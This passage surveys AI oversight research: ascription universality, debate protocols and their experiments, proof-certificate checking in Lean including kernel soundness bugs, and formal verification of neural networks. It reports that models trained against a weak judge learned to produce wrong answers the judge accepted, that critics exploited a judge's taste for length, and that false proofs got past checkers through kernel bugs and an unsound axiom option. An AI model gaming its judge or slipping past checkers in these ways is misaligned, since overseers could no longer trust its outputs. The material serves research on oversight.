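The judge knows these frequencies but has seen neither the file nor the scan. For one patient, it learns that the first doctor's forecast is 30% and the second's is 80%. Only the ten patients with clear scans fit both forecasts, and three of them are ill, so the judge adopts the first forecast of 30% and ignores the second. If it learns only that the second forecast is 80%, its credence is 40/50, or 80%. The first doctor's possible forecasts also average (10 × 30% + 40 × 92.5%) / 50 = 80%, so the equation still holds. The equation fails if the doctors swap roles, because a judge who knows both forecasts believes 30% while the second doctor says 80%.

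If the second doctor had also seen a blood test, hearing "80%" might move the judge from 30% to 50%. The first doctor would then no longer dominate, which is the right result, because the second would know something the first did not.

### Dominating every computation

A system A epistemically dominates a computation C if A's answers dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. No fixed system can do this for every C, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore defines a family of systems, A[C], that grows with C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity. In the practical version, it can also inspect C, for example by sharing a network's weights and activations throughout training. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. Ideally, A[C] would need to be only slightly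 more powerful than C.

This is demanding even when nobody understands C. Suppose C searches for a simple program that labels old images correctly, then runs it on new ones. The program's success on the old images is a reason to trust it, so A can't dismiss it as a black box and must learn whatever else it implies about the images. In a harder case, the program makes predictions by simulating a room atom by atom. If the room contains two people, A may have to translate facts about the atoms into facts about the people. Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian reasoner could find such translations, but calls this part of the argument speculative.

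### Whose trust counts

Dominance depends on the judge. A judge who knows a fact that A doesn't know can't always defer to A, so a universal system must know everything the judge knows. The engineers who build a system might therefore find it universal while its users do not. Christiano hopes a better definition would remove this dependence, probably by addressing justified belief directly.

Christiano argues that the judge's trust is enough for now. If people worry about AI because they expect it to trick its judges, a judge they don't expect it to trick removes that reason for worry, though something bad may still happen. A search through enough computations might also find one that fools the judge, so Christiano would apply the requirement to the whole search.

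Two of the definition's terms remain informal. One is "reasonable": a reasonable method of ascribing beliefs must not itself supply the knowledge it ascribes. Otherwise, we could interpret a program that always prints "yes" as knowing every theorem we ask it about, even though the knowledge would come from us. Christiano gives examples of reasonable methods but no definition, and calls the lack of one the biggest source of informality.

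A "nice" Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology". Openness roughly means that, if Φ is true, one can confirm it by reading finitely many entries of the tables to finite precision. "The first forecast is between 29% and 31%" qualifies, but "the first forecast is exactly 30%" does not. Christiano adds this restriction to avoid paradoxes like the mind-reader, where the forecast of X determines whether X is true. A judge who learned the exact forecast would know for certain whether X is true and could never agree with the forecast, but one who learned only that it is between 49% and 51% could still be unsure about X.

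One of several objections from commenters on the post was that behaviour does not determine an agent's beliefs, so we would be prescribing beliefs to C instead of discovering them. In a related exchange, Christiano replied that the definition does not assume there is a fact about what a system believes. He said one could even ascribe to an addition program beliefs about which sums please God, because made-up beliefs are easy to dominate, and only beliefs that are accurate because of C's own work are hard to match. This reply deals with arbitrary beliefs, but it does not settle which methods are reasonable.

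Another commenter noted that the equation fails if X is a random number the judge has just thought of, and suggested the weaker condition that once the judge knows the first forecast of X, nothing else about the tables should change its estimate. Christiano replied with a counterexample of this form. The judge has secretly chosen one of two boxes, and the forecasters know which box holds a prize. The first forecaster gives a 50% chance that the judge chose the right box. If the judge then learns where the forecaster thinks the prize is, its credence that it chose the right box jumps to nearly 0% or 100%, so the weaker condition fails too.

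Designers may need to limit what a human judge sees, to prevent manipulation, so the same commenter asked why anyone should rely on a judge who knows less than they do. Christiano replied that if you would expect an AI to be safe even if you knew little chemistry, you should be fairly reassured, though the AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. Christiano also conceded that needing such an argument was a sign that the definition was deficient.

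A more basic limitation is that a judge can trust a system for bad reasons. If invalid arguments persuade the judge, a system that produces them could meet the definition, so the definition's reliability depends on the judge and the procedure that informs them.

### Debate with a limited judge

Christiano's candidates for a universal system include debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge who could not settle the question alone. If one system says that a patient has a disease and the other replies that the scan on page 40 rules it out, the judge only has to check that page.

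The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the honest debater to win using only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited power. An honest first debater must convince the judge with probability at least *c* > 1/2 when the correct answer is yes, and an honest second debater must keep that probability to at most *s* < 1/2 when the correct answer is no.

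In the simplest protocol, the first debater writes out every step of its reasoning. The second points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

Human judgements can also be uncertain. In the paper's example, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as flawed and estimates a 75% probability that a human would agree. If its opponent objects, human raters examine that study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

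Small errors in these probabilities can add up. If a conclusion requires 100 judgements to hold, and each goes from certain to 99% certain, the probability that they all hold falls from 100% to 37%. The theorem uses a number K to limit this effect: if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. However, the constant is far from practical, as the published protocol uses 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples, or about 20 million when K is 1. A version of the proof in Lean has different constants.

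The guarantee covers a single answer, if the debater opposing it is honest and competent. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that people could in principle have checked the whole argument. Since the theorem treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, a debate can at best reach the verdict that humans would reach by checking carefully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list fallible judges as an open problem.

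In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) again assume all-powerful debaters and count the bits the judge must read. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge reads at most about 23 bits. One debater writes down the value at every gate, the other uses 20 bits to name a faulty gate, and the judge reads that gate's output and two inputs. This works because an all-powerful debater can always find the fault.

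### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out an entire argument may take too much work, so in a recursive debate the first debater only splits its claim into subclaims. The second debater chooses one to challenge, the first splits it, and so on until a human can judge what remains. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious problem with this method, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a claim so that both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

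Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, from 31 to 60, or from 61 to 90. Its opponent finds 83 in the last range and wins. If the number is instead the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long, a quick test still shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The opponent has to guess which range contains one, and will probably guess wrong.

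*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, assigns each one a probability instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

If a flaw is equally likely to be in any of ten ranges, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. A prover who can't find the flaw will usually pick a range without it, where the estimate is off by only 10 points, so the prover earns little. An honest prover who knows the answers can find the estimator's larger errors. Rewards grow each round, so the reward for catching an error late in the debate outweighs earlier losses.

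An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subquestion it raises and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do, ρ is 4. If a proof has 100 steps and all of them must hold, ρ is 100. The number of subclaims per round, *q*, must also be small, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

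If these conditions hold on nearly all questions, training that reaches the right equilibrium produces a prover that answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. An estimator can resist a false claim even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. The guarantee is an average over questions and does not certify any one answer. It also doesn't show how to find a good estimator. The proof constructs one by a procedure nobody could run, because each step requires the correct answers.

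The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision includes their correction.

### Protocols from 2026

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. The second debater can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it never needs to know where the flaw is.

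Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support a method, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong. A random pick from the 66 then finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the first debater says that only 50 do, one error could overturn the conclusion, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50, so the second debater can reject that argument as too sensitive.

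With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, each debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. The chance that a false answer survives 293 debates is therefore below 1%. Checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. Unlike the prover-estimator guarantee, this one holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

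Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. The number of judgements must grow at least as fast as ρ to the power of the number of levels. Debate is therefore poorly suited to long deductions in which every step matters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs for those.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. In their alternative, a single untrusted system has to convince the verifier. This works only if the conclusion would stay the same even if a fraction ε of the human judgements were wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the judgements. In the most efficient version, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, but that version is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power.

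### Whether debate helps real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 non-experts across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A single adviser arguing for one answer did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

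Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model judging the stronger one's answers. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a judge benefits from one good objection it can check.

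Training debaters to win puts more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

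This worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

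## The view that conclusions should be checked and the reasoner left unspecified

Debaters can exploit a judge who favours long objections or confident wording. Another approach replaces the judge with a short program. The reasoner must supply a certificate with every conclusion, and the program checks only the certificate. If the program is sound, it accepts no wrong conclusions, so it should not matter whether the reasoner is opaque, careless or dishonest.

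Checking only the conclusions removes the need to define good reasoning, choose a prior or say what a network believes. Each guarantee covers a single answer and still holds after the network is retrained. This approach works best in mathematics, where a sufficiently detailed proof is already a certificate.

### What a proof checker does

Finding a factor of 8,051 takes a search, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm with one multiplication that they are factors. Proofs are also easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with 20 plausible moves at each step. Someone looking for the proof faces about 10 trillion possible sequences and needs insight to avoid trying most of them, while someone checking it only has to examine ten steps.

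A formal proof includes the steps that proofs written for people skip because they seem obvious. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most of the code in a proof assistant such as Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, for example by filling in routine steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the result. A mistake in the rest of the code should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

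Here is a complete Lean proof, which Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, uses as an example:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is `2 + 2 = 4`, and the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel therefore has to establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. Every natural number in Lean is either 0 or the successor of another number. If S means "the successor of", then 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Applying them gives

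2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(S(S(S(0)))).

Both sides are now identical, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the right side would have one S too many and the kernel would reject it. (In practice, Lean's kernel uses a fast arithmetic library for such sums.)

A proof can also start from premises:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
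```

Here `h` stands for a proof that P and Q are both true. The kernel works out that `h.right` proves Q and `h.left` proves P, so the pair proves "Q and P", as the statement requires. If the halves were swapped, the pair would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it. If P is "the patient has a fever" and Q is "the patient has a rash", the kernel guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premise, not that the patient has either symptom.

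### Mathematics that AI wrote and a kernel checked

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question two months later exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. Mathematicians expected a formal version of the corrected proof to take years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote one in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they worked largely autonomously, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do next. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

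The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded with a platform that mapped each statement to the simpler statements it depended on. An agent could prove a statement by assuming those simpler ones, which other agents were proving. Because the kernel checked each proof, the agents could build on one another's work without trusting one another.

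Excerpts in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* show one agent misremembering a standard number and another cancelling a term on the wrong side of an equation. On the project's last morning, an agent approved a false lemma after arguing that one case was fine, and a second agent computed that case and found a counterexample. The false lemma could have wasted days of work, but it could not have entered the finished proof unless Lean's kernel was faulty. This is strong evidence for the view, because a reasoner that made frequent mistakes produced a very long argument with no invalid steps.

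Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems and confirmed that the final one rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no gaps. A separate tool confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference version and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, written by a different programmer in another language, also accepted the proof. No one has refereed the proof as mathematics, and the files have almost no explanatory comments. On this view, neither fact is a reason to doubt the theorem, though both make the proof less useful to mathematicians.

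Checking a proof this long needs no insight, but it does need a lot of time and memory. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, ran out of memory trying to compile the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, recounts that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and that Anthropic then lent him a larger machine.

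The classification of finite simple groups was a bigger task. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem states that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people and lists 715 source papers and books.

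The work exposed errors that human readers had missed for decades. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton and colleagues proved it in a different way. The kernel verified the new proof, but by mid-November Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions in the formal statement.

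Nine days after that announcement, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

All three projects formalised mathematics that experts already accepted. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was a harder test because there was no accepted proof to follow. In November 2026 Alpöge published a proof that an AI had written in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians and programmers rushed to run it through checkers, including one Breitner had just created. They could establish that the proof was correct before anyone understood it.

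In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Three retractions are too few to compare error rates between papers with and without Lean code, but Lean's kernel would catch a sign error in any step it checked. The code does not always cover the whole paper, though. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result.

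### Whether the checker is sound

All of this depends on the kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published the proof, which was produced with AI assistance and exploited a missing check in the kernel. It purported to disprove the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

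If a bug like this lets a kernel accept one false statement, the kernel can be made to accept any other, because anything follows from a contradiction. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any statement.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that this undermines the case for storing proofs so that independent programs can check them. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Some proof assistants use an older design in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create theorems, so they don't need to store proofs.

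Two days later, however, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence that a second checker can help. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone was relying on. Even if Paulson's objection holds, a stored proof also lets people who distrust the original program write their own checker.

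Lean's developers have since tried to prove a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the checker that Breitner used on the Riemann hypothesis. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote the program and a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would go unnoticed only if it affected both versions in the same way.

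Users can also weaken the guarantee without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof of a few lines that Lean appeared to accept. The proof used an option that takes the output of compiled code as an axiom, and for one string operation the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's definition. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals the trick, because it shows a fourth axiom besides the standard three.

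Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But checking conclusions is supposed to work even when the reasoner is dishonest, and the better such a reasoner is at finding bugs, the more reliable the checker has to be. In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more soundness problems, all found by AI testing.

### Models trained to prove their answers

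The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem were general-purpose models. By contrast, the self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) are networks trained to answer one kind of question and prove to a verifier that the answer is right. Their test case was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. The model outputs 18 together with the numbers 4 and −5, and the verifier checks that 18 divides both inputs and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so none can be larger than 18. A model that answered 9 could not produce a valid certificate, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. An answer of 36 would fail because 36 does not divide 198.

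Such a model can be trained to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted, or trained by reinforcement learning, where it generates its own attempts and learns from those that succeed. A small network trained by imitation gave the right divisor for almost every pair but could prove it for only about 60% of them. When the training examples also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, it could prove the divisor for about 96%.

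That 96% is an average over pairs drawn from a particular distribution, and the model might fail every time on much larger numbers. The verifier's soundness does not depend on the distribution, and in this example it never accepts a wrong answer. A user who receives an accepted answer can therefore ignore the 96%, which only indicates how often the model will be useful.

This approach is limited because someone must first design a sound verifier for the task. That is easy for common divisors, because mathematics defines the right answer, but nobody has a procedure that accepts only true diagnoses of a patient's disease.

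### Checking reasoning outside mathematics

Checking conclusions extends most easily to software, because a program is already a formal object. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input.

Reasoning about the world is usually written in ordinary language, so a system has to translate it into logic before checking it. VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for the chain of reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Suppose one step is "this patient takes warfarin, so aspirin is risky for this patient". VeriCoT translates the step and looks for the premises it needs, which are that the patient takes warfarin and that aspirin is risky for everyone who does. Premises can come from the source text, earlier steps or common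 knowledge. The step is valid if an automatic solver finds that the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true.

Feng, Weir and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical questions, and found that passing the check strongly predicted a correct final answer. Passing gives weaker assurance than a kernel's approval of a proof, because a language model translates the reasoning into logic and proposes the common-knowledge premises, and it can get either wrong. The solver will approve a step that follows validly from a premise the model invented.

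Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, published in July, tries to stop models from inventing evidence. The system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables of data. Suppose the question is which state has the highest rate of HIV infection:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal statement with a blank for the answer.
2. The model asks a tool for figures from the table. The tool is ordinary software, and it attaches to each result a record of the query and the source. The model cannot create such a record itself.
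3. Rules that someone audited in advance for this table connect its cells to facts about the world, for example that a number in a certain column is a state's infection rate.
4. The model fills in the blank and writes a proof from these facts. If Lean's kernel accepts it, the system labels the answer "Verified". Otherwise, the model can revise the proof until it runs out of attempts, and then the system abstains.

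The system also has lower grades of evidence, such as "Plausible", and no rule for raising a grade, so a conclusion can never be graded higher than its weakest premise. Ren proves that if the kernel, the tools and the audited rules are correct, no "Verified" answer can appear without a tool's record to support it, however badly the model behaves.

Ren tested the system on 120 numerical questions from TableBench, a set of questions about tables:

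| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| EG-VAR, with formal statements prepared in advance | 120 of 120 |
| The same model with the same tools but no proof | 114 of 120 |
| The model reading the table directly | 107 of 120 |

The system certified every answer in this test, and all were correct. But six extra correct answers is a modest gain, and no errors in 120 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5%. The difference was larger when Ren altered the tables to conflict with what the models had learned in training. EG-VAR always followed the table, while Claude Sonnet followed it in 80–90% of cases with the same tools but no proof, and in 50–80% without tools.

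In those tests, the formal statements were ready in advance. When the language model had to write them, Claude Sonnet mistranslated 3.3% of the questions and Claude Opus mistranslated 1.7%. The kernel cannot detect these errors, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. Another 4.2% of the questions were ambiguous. These are good results for short, mostly unambiguous questions about a single table. They do not show how often the method would succeed on a patient's file, where the relevant facts are spread over many documents and few are numbers in a column.

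### Premises, omissions and the reasoner itself

Ren's guarantee concerns where evidence came from. If a clerk typed the wrong infection rate into the table, the system will derive a false answer from that rate and label it "Verified". Recording a figure's source prevents the model from making the figure up, but someone still has to judge whether the source is right.

Some premises are choices, not facts. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) argues that on serious public matters a chatbot should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that auditors can check and citizens can challenge. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". In Jülich's example, a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. A certificate might cite a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, and show that the case meets a threshold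 of $500,000. The citizen could accept all of that and still ask why the threshold is $500,000. The certificate makes that choice visible, but the institution that set the threshold has to defend it.

Adding premises to a valid proof never makes it invalid, a property that suits mathematics better than medicine. A scan on page 40 of a patient's file can overturn a diagnosis that the first 39 pages supported. Suppose a system proves that, given the patient's symptoms, the probability of disease is 90%. The checker will accept this proof whether or not the scan exists, because the statement is only about the symptoms. Requiring the further premise that nothing else in the file matters would solve this problem, but a model that overlooked the scan might wrongly supply that premise too. A certificate can therefore rule out invalid inference, and a tool's records can rule out invented evidence,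 but the model can still overlook available evidence.

A certificate also doesn't reveal anything about the system that produced it. A model whose last thousand proofs were valid may give terrible advice on a question that has no proof, and a model that can prove many things may prove only those that favour one side. In Christiano's example, a network designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. The network could supply a valid proof that the computer does arithmetic correctly, and the overseer would learn about the backdoor only by asking for a proof that there isn't one. To ask for that proof, the overseer would have to suspect a backdoor and be able to define it.

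## The view that the network itself must be proved correct

A certificate covers only one conclusion. A guarantee about all of a network's answers requires a proof about its weights. Like a correctness proof for a sorting program, this proof must show that every input in a stated set, tested or not, leads to an output with a stated property.

Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the task formally. Given a network, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier must show that no input in X leads to an output in S. For a network that estimates the risk of a disease from ten blood measurements, X could be all combinations of normal readings and S could be all estimates above 20%.

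Testing can't replace such a proof, because a network can pass a test that looks thorough and still violate its specification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes two networks with hidden violations that standard searches have trouble finding. A simple tool that used one of those searches found none, while the competition's winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, found 45. The designers chose these cases to defeat ordinary searches, so we can't infer from the result how common hidden violations are.

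### How to bound a network's output

Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. If the total is negative, ReLU replaces it with 0, and otherwise it leaves the total alone. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- output = h₁ + h₂

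Suppose the output is a confidence score that must stay below 1.5. The simplest way to prove this is to push intervals through the network:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is −1 at its lowest (inputs 0 and 1) and 1 at its highest (inputs 1 and 0).
2. ReLU removes the negative part, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The same reasoning applies to h₂.
4. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is sound because no input gives an output outside it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) requires every step to be sound, meaning that the computed range must contain every value the real layer can produce. If the whole range satisfies the specification, so does the network. Here the range goes up to 2, so the proof fails, but this does not mean that some input gives a score of 1.5. The calculation allows both units to reach 1 at once, which is impossible because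 each input would have to exceed the other.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the impossible combination. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, so h₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, h₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1. The inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 1, so 1 is the true maximum.

One split was enough because it settled both units. In general, every unit may need its own split, so there can be up to 4 cases for two units, 1,024 for ten, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verifiers avoid most of these by splitting only where a bound is still too loose and by skipping units whose totals cannot change sign. They can't always avoid a very large number of cases, because the general problem is NP-hard.

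A verifier can also split the inputs. If we halve the range of each input, we get four boxes, and plain intervals prove a maximum of 1 in every box. Splitting is practical for a network with five inputs, but a small colour picture has 3,072, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splits. Instead of a plain interval, a verifier can keep a formula that refers back to the inputs. For any total *t* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*t*) is at most 0.5*t* + 0.5. Therefore

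h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the bound of 1 follows without any splits. A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several directions. If two quantities move along the same direction, the zonotope records that they vary together.

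These bounds are still approximations. When x₁ equals x₂, h₁ is 0, but the formula allows 0.5. In a deep network, these gaps accumulate from layer to layer, so the best verifiers combine tight bounds with splitting.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an influential verifier in *Reluplex* (2017). The name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving linear problems. Reluplex looks for an input on which the network violates the specification. It starts with values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may violate some of the ReLU rules, then repairs those violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only if repeated repairs fail. If it rules out every case, no such input exists.

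Their test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This is a real safety requirement that covers a continuous range of situations rather than a list of test flights.

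Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark, with four properties to check on all 45 networks and six to check on one network each, or 186 cases in total. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers resolved all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, often in only a few seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47.

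### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

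The overall share hides large differences between problems. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
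| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
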